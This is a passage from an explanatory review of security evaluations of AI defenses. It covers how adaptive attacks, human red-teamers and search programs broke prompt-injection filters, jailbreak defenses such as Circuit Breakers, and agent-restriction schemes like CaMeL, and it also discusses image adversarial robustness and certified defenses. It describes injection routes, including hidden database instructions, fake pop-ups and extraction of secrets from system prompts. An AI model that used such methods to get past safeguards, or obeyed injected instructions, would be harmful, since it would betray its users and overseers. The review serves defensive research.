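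Both defenses helped against a standard handwritten attack, which scored 0.52 and 0.46 against the undefended model and never more than 0.14 against the two defended ones. The same attack scored 0.68 and 0.75 against GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained with a defense called Instruction Hierarchy. That defense ranks the developer's instructions above text from elsewhere.

The remaining two defenses are detectors, and both scored well on AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks contaminated texts above clean ones (1 is perfect). AUC does not evaluate the fixed cut-off that a detector needs in practice. PromptGuard scored 0.92 on one set of tasks and caught every handwritten attack there, but it also flagged 89% of the clean texts. Attention Tracker scored 1.00 on both sets but missed 69% of the attacks in the harder one. When Jia and colleagues adapted the attack and let it reword the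 injected instruction, Attention Tracker missed at least 96% of the attacks on both sets.

### How the twelve defenses are meant to work

Nasr and colleagues released their study in October 2025 and published it at USENIX Security 2026, a computer-security conference. They picked defenses based on four different ideas.

The simplest defenses improve the prompt. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching are meant to stop prompt injection. Spotlighting adds markers to show the model which text to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. A third method, RPO, is meant to stop jailbreaks and uses an optimization program to find protective text to add to the prompt.

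Another approach is to train the model on attacks. Nasr and colleagues put StruQ in this group, along with the jailbreak defense Circuit Breakers and Meta SecAlign, a version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B retrained to resist prompt injection.

Filters leave the model unchanged and use a separate classifier to block suspicious text. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small language models trained on harmless text and known attacks. The fourth filter, Model Armor, is a proprietary Google product.

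The last two defenses use a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably taken control of it. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call must have come from the outside text, since the second run didn't include the user's request.

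### Four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues attacked the defenses with three kinds of program and a crowd of people. The first kind follows gradients, and they used it only against RPO because they consider such programs unreliable for text. They used the second, a language model that learns by trial and error to write better attacks, against RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel. The third is a search program in which a language model revises the most promising earlier attempts.

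The search program and the human attackers tested the other eight defenses in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles messages, bookings and files. The program had up to 800 tries at each of 80 cases. The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls but weren't told whether a defense was in place.

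None of these methods was new. Nasr and colleagues wanted to show that existing methods are strong enough to break a defense when adapted to it and run with enough computing power. They checked every successful attack by hand, because automatic judges of success are unreliable.

### What the re-test found

The table gives results for ten of the twelve defenses. The earlier figures marked "authors" are claims by the people who proposed the defense. The others come from Nasr and colleagues, who ran AgentDojo's standard handwritten attack themselves. StruQ's 4% is the figure Jia and colleagues quote. MELON's figure is the published result quoted in *Indirect Prompt Injections* by Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), who say they could not fully reproduce it.

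| Defense | Idea | Attack success before the adaptive test | Who measured it | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | Re-testers | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | Re-testers | 95% |
| StruQ | Training | 4% | Authors | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 2% | Authors | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 3.8% | Authors | 100% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | Re-testers | 90% |
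| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | Re-testers | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | Re-testers | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | Re-testers | 90% |
| MELON | Secret check | 0.95% | Authors | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge |

The rows for prompting and filters are for agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro. MELON's adaptive figures are for Llama 3.3 70B, but its claim is for GPT-4o. Because the tests differ so much, readers can't use the table to rank the defenses.

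RPO did no better than the rest, with the trial-and-error attacker succeeding in 98% of cases and the gradient program in 96%. Data Sentinel needs a different measure because the original paper also tested whether an attacker could get the model to do another task properly. Nasr and colleagues used two tasks, judging the mood of a text and spotting spam, and tried to make the model do one when the user had asked for the other. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as a model with no defense. The original paper had reported that Data Sentinel missed almost no attacks.

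Some of the defenses did little even against the old handwritten attack. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, that attack succeeded in 30% of cases with no defense, 28% with Spotlighting or Model Armor, and 26% with PromptGuard. Nasr and colleagues mention success rates as low as 1% for static attacks on the prompting defenses, but the 1% comes from running Spotlighting on top of Meta SecAlign, which alone had already limited the same attack to 5%.

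In the re-testers' run, Meta SecAlign cut the handwritten attack's success rate from 35% on ordinary Llama 3.3 70B to 5%, not far from the 2% originally reported. The adaptive attack succeeded in 96% of cases on Meta SecAlign and 100% on the ordinary model. The original figure was roughly right for the handwritten attack, but it didn't show that the defense would stop attacks in general.

PIGuard held up best, with attacks succeeding 71% of the time, compared with 100% with no defense. But it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. The test favored the attacker, because the search program could see PIGuard's confidence score after each try, which many real attackers could not.

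Hiding MELON's design from the attacker gave it little protection. With no information about the defense, the search program reached a 76% success rate by finding attacks that worked only in the run with the user's real request. When Nasr and colleagues gave the program the details of MELON's design, as Kerckhoffs's rule requires, its success rate rose to 95%.

The success rate in this study is the share of cases in which at least one of up to 800 attempts worked, though it often took far fewer. When the search program succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it needed a median of 13 attempts with no defense and 46 with PIGuard. An operator who notices and blocks repeated failures would therefore face fewer successful attacks than the table suggests, and most of the defenses would give that operator only a little extra time.

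He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven of the same defenses on much smaller models and found a smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks. For each defense, they compared the most successful attack of each kind. On one model, the average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a second model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some of the difference may come from the choice of cases, because the static figure covers 420 cases and the adaptive one covers 40 from what He and colleagues call a "vulnerable subset". They were also introducing their own defense, which gave them a reason to want the older ones to look weak.

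### Circuit Breakers

Circuit Breakers has the longest record of re-tests among these defenses. Zou, Phan and colleagues presented it in June 2024, in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, as a way out of the contest between attackers and defenders. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse, and a jailbreak gets around the refusal. Circuit Breakers is instead meant to disrupt the model's internal processing whenever it starts to produce something harmful, whatever the prompt.

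They did this by retraining the model with two aims. Let *h* be the list of internal values that the original model computes for a text, and *h′* the list that the retrained model computes. The training minimizes

*c*₁ · max(0, cos(*h*, *h′*)) on harmful texts + *c*₂ · ‖*h* − *h′*‖ on ordinary texts

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The first term pushes the model's processing of harmful text away from its original state, and the maximum stops the push once the cosine reaches zero. The second term, the distance between the old and new values, keeps the model's behavior on ordinary text the same. Only the first term counts at the start of training, but the two have equal weight by the end.

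Zou and colleagues tested the result on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, under nine kinds of attack and with no attack. On a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. Cygnet, a version that added other methods of controlling internal values, reduced it to 0.8%. They called the method "highly robust against adversarial attacks" and stressed that the model had not seen these attacks in training, though that does not mean the attacks were adapted to the defense.

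The test was more demanding than most because it included an attack that directly changes the numbers the model converts each token into, rather than the text itself. This lets an attacker make smaller changes than text allows. Zou and colleagues called this threat model unrealistically strong and reported that the attack succeeded 9.6% of the time with the defense, down from 80.4% without it.

About a month later, Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to the same kind of attack and succeeded 100% of the time. The re-test contradicts one line of the original results. It is weaker evidence against the main claim, because a chatbot's users can only send it text, and Schwinn acknowledged that the finding might not carry over to realistic attacks.

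The evidence about text came in October 2025, when Nasr and colleagues reported 100% success on HarmBench with their trial-and-error attacker. The attacker ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each harmful request, many more chances than most real attackers get, and learned from the results. They report only the overall rate, not rates by model or type of request. Still, the result refutes a claim of robustness against attacks in general.

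Nasr and colleagues explain the failure of all three training defenses by saying that training on a fixed set of known attacks didn't generalize to new ones. This explanation fits StruQ and Meta SecAlign but fits Circuit Breakers poorly, because Zou and colleagues designed that method as an alternative to training on attacks. Their training data contained harmful answers, often with the requests removed, so that the defense would not depend on how a request was worded. Circuit Breakers probably failed for a different reason, which the re-test doesn't identify.

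### Credit that belongs to the model

A low attack success rate can have causes other than the defense. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ten prompt-injection defenses on several models in *AutoDojo*. The standard handwritten attack from AgentDojo succeeded in only 0.3% of cases against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense. Any defense added to this model, even one that does nothing, will therefore show a success rate close to zero for that attack.

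A fair measure of a defense is how much it lowers a given attack's success rate. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and the handwritten attack, a defense can lower that rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. Readers can't work out this reduction if a paper reports only the success rate with the defense in place.

Nasr and colleagues' results for GPT-5 Mini show how misleading a static test can be. The handwritten attack never succeeded against this model, with or without a defense, so the model itself and all seven defenses they added to it looked perfect. But their search program succeeded in 75% of cases with no defense, 75% with PromptGuard, 81% with Protect AI's detector, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. PIGuard and Spotlighting therefore probably helped this model, while the other two had no measurable effect, a difference that could not have shown up in the static test.

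The problem will grow as models improve. Developers now train their models to resist well-known attacks, so a fixed list of old attacks will succeed less and less often against any defense added to the model. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found a related weakness in the benchmarks. They wrote a simple filter that uses a language model to remove suspicious instructions from tool outputs. With GPT-4o, it cut the success rate of AgentDojo's handwritten attack from 58% to zero. They concluded that the benchmarks need stronger attacks, and they added an adaptive attack of their own.

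Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo so that adaptive testing would take fewer resources. A language model rewrites the hidden text for six rounds, receiving only a count of successful attacks after each one. It has no access to the agent's internal values or the identity of the defense. Even so, it raised the attack success rate against PIGuard from zero to 28.0% on GPT-4o mini. Success rose from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, another filter, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI's detector.

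PIGuard's adaptive results therefore vary widely. It let through 71% of attacks in the study by Nasr and colleagues. In AutoDojo, it let through 28.0% on GPT-4o mini and 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacker in the Nasr study had hundreds of tries per case and saw the detector's confidence, while AutoDojo's had six rounds and needed a single text that would work on users with different requests. An adaptive success rate depends on the defense, the model and the attacker's budget, so presenting it as a property of the defense alone can mislead readers.

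AutoDojo also understates how vulnerable some defenses are. Ma and colleagues required each new attack to differ from the older ones it started from, and against some weak defenses the new attacks did worse than the handwritten one. As with image defenses, a defense should be judged by its worst result across all attacks.

Attack success also depends on how much the user's request leaves open. Ma and colleagues found that AutoDojo got past PIGuard on GPT-4o mini in 17.3% of cases when the user spelled out the action and all its details. It got past in 54.2% of cases when the user left the choice of action to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. A hidden instruction can look like ordinary data in the second case, because the agent is already looking for things to do. A benchmark with mostly precise requests will therefore make a filter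 look safer than it would be for people who make open-ended ones.

Not every defense in AutoDojo collapsed. Those that restrict what the agent may do, regardless of what it reads, held up better than filters. Some members of the AutoDojo team helped create three of the ten defenses, including PIGuard. The bad result for PIGuard is more credible because it went against their interest, but the good results for the other two call for some caution.

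### Two more cases from 2026

The JBShield paper tested its jailbreak detector against an adaptive attack but still reached the wrong conclusion. The detector examines a model's internal values for two signals: one that a request is harmful, and another that it resembles a known type of jailbreak. It flags a prompt only if both signals are strong. The adaptive attack was designed to weaken the first signal and strengthen the second, and the paper reported that it never succeeded on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters.

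Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, thought that requiring both signals was a weakness, because an attacker needs to suppress only one. Their first attempts did not work reliably. The third version of their attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five settings, and 53.4% of the time in the setting where it worked best. It succeeded at most 30.7% of the time against the full system, which adds a step to counteract the prompts it flags. JBShield therefore still stops many attacks by someone who knows how it works, but far fewer than the reported 0% success rate implied.

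Derya and Sunar then proposed their own detector. They attacked it with full knowledge of its design and report that their best attempt succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. JBShield's creators had offered the same kind of evidence, which is not enough to rely on until other researchers have tried to break the detector.

The second case concerns agents that browse the web and view pages as images. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, placed harmless-looking pop-ups on copies of ten real websites and revised them for up to ten rounds against each defense. They tested 10 defense set-ups for agents that see only a screenshot and 11 for agents that also read the page's code. The agents completed the attacker's goal, such as downloading a file or typing into a fake sign-in page, in about 92%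 of cases with both kinds of agent. The attacks succeeded partly because they were adapted to each defense, and partly because the pop-ups showed no sign of where their buttons led, so a defense that inspects only the screenshot lacked the information it needed.

### People and programs

Attackers of image models worked by writing better programs, since nobody finds adversarial pixels by hand. People can write attacks on language models directly, and they still find failures that programs miss.

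Nasr and colleagues could compare the people in the competition with the search program on 29 combinations of defense, model and task. At least one person succeeded on every combination. The search program succeeded on 69% of them with up to 800 queries each, and AgentDojo's handwritten attack succeeded on none. Testing with only the search program would have missed nearly a third of the failures.

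The comparison favors the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each combination while the program had a single run. Individual results were much closer to the program's. Three participants attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, only about two combinations more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would improve the program's result considerably, because its results varied a lot from run to run.

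Most individual attempts by people failed. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions worked without a defense and 0.4% worked against MELON, but participants still found 69 successful attacks on MELON across the models in the competition. On a different task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 23.8% succeeded against PromptGuard. The rate was probably higher with PromptGuard because the two challenges drew different mixes of skilled and unskilled participants, not because the filter made the agent easier to attack. The average submission is therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do.

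## How typical are the broken defenses, and which have held up?

Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen image defenses they tested, and Nasr and colleagues got past all twelve language-model defenses. Because the re-testers picked their targets, neither result shows how often published defenses fail in general. Suppose that 30 of 100 published defenses are weak and an expert can usually tell which. An expert who picks twelve to attack will probably break all twelve, even though the other 70 are sound.

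Selection can also make the failure rate look too low. Tramèr and colleagues took only papers from leading conferences, and defenses from obscure venues that nobody re-tested may well be worse. The 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues partly avoids this problem because it covered every paper from one conference that met a fixed rule, but only nine papers did. A better estimate requires running the same test on many defenses not chosen for their weakness.

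### The same attack on 35 papers

The best estimate of this kind comes from Croce and Hein's *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). They built AutoAttack, a program that runs four attacks with fixed settings, and used it to test more than 50 image classifiers from 35 papers.

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are improved versions of projected gradient descent. The ordinary version requires the user to choose how far to move at each step, and a bad choice weakens the attack. The improved versions start with large steps and check their progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps helped, or the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step size and restart from the best picture so far.

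The two versions differ in what they try to increase. A classifier gives each label a score, and the usual measure of error, cross-entropy, converts the scores into probabilities. When the right label's probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the difference to zero, the gradient is also zero and the attack stalls. Multiplying every score by a large number can cause this without changing a single decision. Croce and Hein's alternative measure avoids the problem by using a ratio:

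−(right label's score − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the right label scores 9 and the next two score 6 and 3, the value is −3/6, or −0.5. Scores of 900, 600 and 300 also give −0.5, so the attack can still make progress. One defended model kept almost 80% accuracy against the cross-entropy version but only 40% against all four attacks together.

The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth changes random squares of the image and needs no gradient. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

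Croce and Hein compared the accuracy they measured for the 49 models that make no random choices with the accuracy reported in each model's original paper. Their figure was lower for every model but one, which was within 0.03 points of its published figure. The original test of that model had used an attack that needed much more computation.

| Fall in accuracy under attack | Number of models |
|---|---|
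| None | 1 |
| Less than 5 points | 27 |
| 5 to 10 points | 8 |
| 10 to 30 points | 5 |
| More than 30 points | 8 |

The median fall in accuracy was about 4 points, so most of these papers slightly overstated defenses that worked roughly as described. Part of the difference may not be an error, since some papers used only a subset of the test images. But 13 models lost more than 10 points, and five of those ended with less than 1% accuracy.

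Croce and Hein also tested nine models that make random choices, from three papers, and seven of them lost more than 10 points. Across all the results, 12 of the 35 papers had at least one model that lost more than 10 points. So about a third of the papers were badly wrong, a much smaller share than the studies with hand-picked targets suggest.

The true share is probably higher, because AutoAttack was not adapted to any of the defenses and so gives only a minimum for how much each paper overstated its defense's robustness. k-Winners-Take-All was supposed to keep 52% accuracy, and AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%. The random-squares attack lowered it to 8% when Croce and Hein ran it for longer, and in the 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues, an attack adapted to the defense brought a similar model's accuracy close to zero. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey of robustness testing, cites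 a later attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

The sample has its own bias. Several teams did not answer Croce and Hein or could not supply a model or code, and teams that share their work may be more careful than average. Many of the 35 papers also propose variants of adversarial training, which has the best record of any image defense. There is no comparable estimate for language-model defenses, because each re-test of them described above covers about a dozen at most.

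### Privacy and unlearning

The same kind of failure occurs in privacy defenses. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, re-tested five methods for stopping an attacker from working out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. The original tests had mostly reported the attacker's average success across all records, which can hide a complete loss of privacy for a few people. An attacker who can identify one person in a thousand with certainty and guesses about everyone else is right 50.05% of the time, which looks like perfect privacy.

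When Aerni and colleagues used stronger attacks and measured the leak for the most exposed records, they found that the original tests had understated it by about a factor of ten. None of the five methods did better than a well-tuned version of an older technique that adds random noise during training.

Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a language model so that even a successful jailbreak can't retrieve it. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested it in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. A small amount of further training on unrelated text restored most of the supposedly removed knowledge, which suggests that unlearning had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. This attack requires access to the model's internal parameters, so it matters most for models that anyone can download. Both groups chose their targets, so their results show that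 the problem extends beyond robustness but don't show how common it is.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the image defense that has held up best. Madry, Makelov and colleagues set it out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018) as a problem with two nested parts:

min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over allowed *δ* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

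Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *x* for a training picture, *y* for its correct label and *L* for the model's error. The inner part is an attack, a search for the allowed change *δ* that raises the error most. The outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the attacked picture. Ordinary training has only the outer part, with *δ* fixed at zero.

The program runs several steps of projected gradient descent on each batch of pictures, then updates the model on the results. With ten attack steps, each update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training.

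Adversarial training comes with no guarantee, because nobody can exactly solve its inner problem of finding the worst attack on each training example. But it adds nothing to the model that would hinder an attacker's search, which probably explains why better attacks have gained so little against it. The 2018 re-test left the CIFAR-10 model with 47% accuracy. In 2020, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of a larger model of the same kind from a reported 47% to 44%.

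Later versions are much stronger. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image defenses by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 adversarially trained models listed there. Under the same limit on pixel changes, the best CIFAR-10 model keeps 75% accuracy, though it still fails on a quarter of the test images.

Robust models also make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared each one with an ordinary model of the same design or, for about half of them, a related design, because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. On average, the robust models were less accurate by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under the usual limit, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, a harder set with a hundred classes. With exact matches only, the average gaps still ranged from 4 to 14 points across the four leaderboards he studied.

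The best robust CIFAR-10 model labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, while the best ordinary model gets 99.5% right. The robust model makes about thirteen times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking, which few companies would accept unless they expected frequent attacks. Papers rarely mention this gap, because they usually compare robust models only with each other.

The protection is also narrow. A model trained against small changes to every pixel may have little resistance to a rotation or to a large change in a few pixels. Talluri describes a test of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at various strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing.

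The progress doesn't seem to have reached commercial products either. Zhang and colleagues used public models and basic methods known for about a decade to alter images, then showed the images to six commercial models that read pictures. The attacks succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time in tests that included passing off one person as another.

### Certified defenses

A certified defense comes with a proof that no allowed change to a given picture can alter its label. One way to prove this is to calculate the range of values each part of the network could take. Suppose one unit calculates 2*a* − *b*, and the allowed changes let *a* vary between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. The result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The program passes these ranges through the network layer by layer until it has a range for each label's final score. If the lowest possible score for the right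 label is higher than the highest possible score for every other label, no allowed change can make the network choose a wrong label.

These ranges are usually too wide. The calculation assumes that *a* can be at its lowest while *b* is at its highest, even if no real picture produces both at once. The excess grows with every layer, so the method often fails to certify pictures that are robust. Researchers therefore train networks to keep the ranges narrow, which tends to reduce ordinary accuracy.

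Another approach, randomized smoothing, works for larger networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analyzed it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The defense adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If that label wins with probability *p*, which must be above one half, and the noise has standard deviation *σ*, the answer cannot change within a distance of

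*R* = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For pixel values between 0 and 1, *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9 give a distance of about 0.32. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a small color picture, this allows a change of only about 1.5 brightness steps out of 255 to each number. The usual limit in attack tests is 8. More noise would extend the guarantee but would also make the picture harder to recognize. Since the defense has to estimate *p* from a sample, the guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong.

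In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that certified defenses could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when attackers could make larger changes to the images. But a proof does limit how far later attacks can lower a model's reported accuracy. For one MNIST model, the original paper reported 96.4% accuracy under attack and proved that the true figure was at least 93.3%. In Croce and Hein's tests, AutoAttack reduced the measured figure to just under 94.0%. The model's robust accuracy therefore lies between 93.3% and 94.0%, and no future attack can bring the measured figure below 93.3%.

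Even this assumes that the software checking the proof works correctly. Talluri cites a study that found bugs in three established programs of this kind.

### Restricting what an agent can do

No one has a comparable proof that a language model will ignore a hidden instruction. Some researchers have instead tried to limit the damage if the model obeys one. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

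CaMeL uses two language models. The first, the planner, receives only the user's request, such as to find the notes from a meeting and send a summary to a colleague, and writes a short program that lists the steps. The second reads the notes and writes the summary, but it cannot use any tools. A hidden instruction in the notes can therefore distort the summary, but it cannot add a step such as forwarding the user's email. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can block an action that breaks a rule, such as sending private data to an outsider.

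*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the original results for CaMeL. An agent with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace, compared with 84% without it, and used nearly three times as much text. No attack within the stated threat model succeeded.

CaMeL reduced task success more in later tests. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On 112 professional tasks, it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The planner has to write its program before it sees any data, and stronger models seem to cope better with this.

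They also found that CaMeL can fail when agents pass text to each other, even if every agent has it and follows its own rules correctly. In one test, a coordinating agent asked a second agent to look up job applicants in a database and a third to send a colleague the summary. Someone had hidden an instruction in the database. It didn't affect the first two agents, but the coordinator pasted the summary, which contained the instruction, into its request to the third agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also sent the applicants' data to an outsider.

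Such failures were rare in the wider test, which used fixed attacks. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues then proposed a version that keeps instructions and data separate when agents communicate, and no attack succeeded against it. One member of the team had helped create CaMeL, which is a reason for some caution about the good results and makes the bad result more convincing. The bad result doesn't show that the original paper overclaimed, because CaMeL's guarantee was for a single agent.

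A single agent can still be vulnerable if the attacker only wants to change the content of an action the user requested. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 40 AgentDojo attacks to make only this kind of change, stay on the topic of the user's task, and take effect only under a stated condition. None of the 40 original attacks had worked against a recent model, even with no defense.

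| Defense | Successful attacks (of 40) | User's tasks completed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 1 | 11 |
| PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove hidden instructions | 3 | 36 |
| A small detector | 3 | 16 |

With no defense, 7 of the 40 new attacks succeeded. The difference between one successful attack and three could easily be chance, but the difference between 11 completed tasks and 36 is too large for that. On this small test, CaMeL made the agent nearly useless, and its gain in security is hard to distinguish from PromptArmor's. But Chang and colleagues did not adapt the attacks to any defense. PromptArmor relies on a language model to recognize attacks, as many of the defenses that later failed did, so its protection would probably weaken more than CaMeL's against an attacker who studied it.

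Few adaptive tests of this group of defenses exist so far. In one, AutoDojo, they did better than filters. In another, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of rules. Ordinary software does the checking, but a language model writes the rules and can loosen them during the task. The adaptive attack therefore tried to convince this model that the harmful action was necessary for the task.

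Ordinary attacks succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack succeeded in only 2.6%. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey, so the low figure may partly reflect a weak attack. They tested one attack template on one small model, far less than Nasr and colleagues tried in their re-test. They also work for a company that sells security tools based on this approach. The defense again made the agent much less useful, with the share of completed tasks falling from 45% to about 26%.

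### Filters on what the model writes

A filter can also check the model's answer before anyone sees it. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets in a chatbot's instructions and had a second language model try to extract them. The attacking model made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds and learned from the replies.

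Five of the defenses relied at least partly on a model's judgment, for example by telling the chatbot to keep the secrets or by asking a second model to screen requests. All five eventually had a severe leak, the weakest after 39 rounds and the strongest after 277, so a test of 25 rounds would have missed all of these leaks. A simple filter that blocked any answer containing text from the hidden instructions had no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

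That zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter searches for exact pieces of the hidden text, and Deep and colleagues counted a leak only if an exact piece appeared in the answer. An answer that conveyed a secret in altered form would have passed the filter and gone uncounted. Most of the team work for a company that sells tools for checking such safeguards. Their result supports only the conclusion that ordinary software can reliably stop a model from repeating a known string. This works because no argument in the prompt can make a text search ignore a match.

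Most harmful answers have no fixed wording, so a filter has to detect them by meaning. The best-known attempt is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of classifiers, one for the user's request and one for the model's answer as it is generated. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained both on artificial examples produced from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. Their main goal was to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions.

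Anthropic offered a reward for breaking an early version. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and none found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions. But this version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A revised version cut the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. Its refusal rate for harmless requests was only 0.38 percentage points higher than the unprotected model's, and it raised computing costs by 23.7%.

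Anthropic then ran a week-long public demonstration in February 2025 that challenged participants to get the system to answer eight questions. Of 339 participants, four succeeded on all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The defense failed at its main goal, though only after many people had spent thousands of hours trying to break it. Anthropic had paid outsiders to attack the system and published the result, so customers could see roughly how much effort a break required. Few of the defenses in the earlier re-tests came with such information.

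### Did the survivors make narrower claims?

The defenses that held up often had lower claimed accuracy under attack than those that broke. Among the models that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10 under the usual limit, the five highest claims ranged from 58.6% to 68.7%. Four of those five models lost between 24 and 40 percentage points in the tests. The fifth had used extra training data, which plausibly explains its unusually good result. But three models with modest claims, between 15% and 32%, also failed, ending below 1%.

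The image defenses that held up differ from those that failed in the reason for expecting them to work, not in the scope of their claims. k-Winners-Take-All and adversarial training were both claimed to resist the same small pixel changes by an attacker with full knowledge. The evidence for k-Winners-Take-All was that particular attacks had failed, but the defense worked by making those attacks fail. A certified defense has an argument that covers every allowed change. Adversarial training has no such argument, but researchers have attacked it for eight years with only small gains.

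Scope matters more among language-model defenses. Circuit Breakers was supposed to resist attacks in general, whereas CaMeL, according to Narisetty and colleagues, explicitly excludes attacks that only mislead the user with false text. The CaMeL paper also demonstrates two ways the system could leak information indirectly, so a later test that finds such a leak confirms what the paper reported.

Chang and colleagues argue that every defense should come with a list of the attacks it covers, because "prompt injection" refers to very different attacks. For example, a system may stop untrusted text from triggering an action now but let it save an instruction in the agent's memory, which the agent may later trust. Describing the defense as stopping untrusted text from choosing the agent's next action, rather than as stopping prompt injection, would avoid hiding this gap.

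A narrow claim is also easier to meet, so a defense's survival is little evidence of its usefulness. The text filter survived partly because its claim was so narrow. CaMeL's claim is broader, but it has been public only since 2025, and Narisetty and colleagues point out that independent testers have not yet run a standard set of strong adaptive attacks on defenses of its kind. The defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke also looked strong until someone ran such a test.

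## Why did the authors' own tests miss the failures?

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defenses. Ten of the teams that built them had tried to break their own defenses not long before, and failed. The task may have been hard, or the teams may have had little reason to keep trying. The evidence only partly distinguishes between these explanations.

### Carlini's explanation

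Carlini (2020) blamed three things, one of which is that testing a defense well is hard, especially for people trained in machine learning. They normally care how a model does on typical inputs, but an attacker needs only one input that fails. He made this argument in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, an essay about the study he had just finished with Tramèr.

Qualified reviewers are also scarce. The most recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences had each received between 50 and 100 defense papers, so some were bound to reach reviewers who could not judge the tests. If a conference randomly assigns three reviewers to each of 75 such papers, and half of its reviewers can recognize a weak test, about nine papers will have no reviewer who can.

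Finally, authors gain little from a thorough test. Someone who spends six months building a defense and then breaks it has nothing to publish, because conferences don't accept negative results. Carlini did not think anyone sets out to test badly. But strong attacks take time, and nobody requires authors to spend it on work that can at best produce a negative result.

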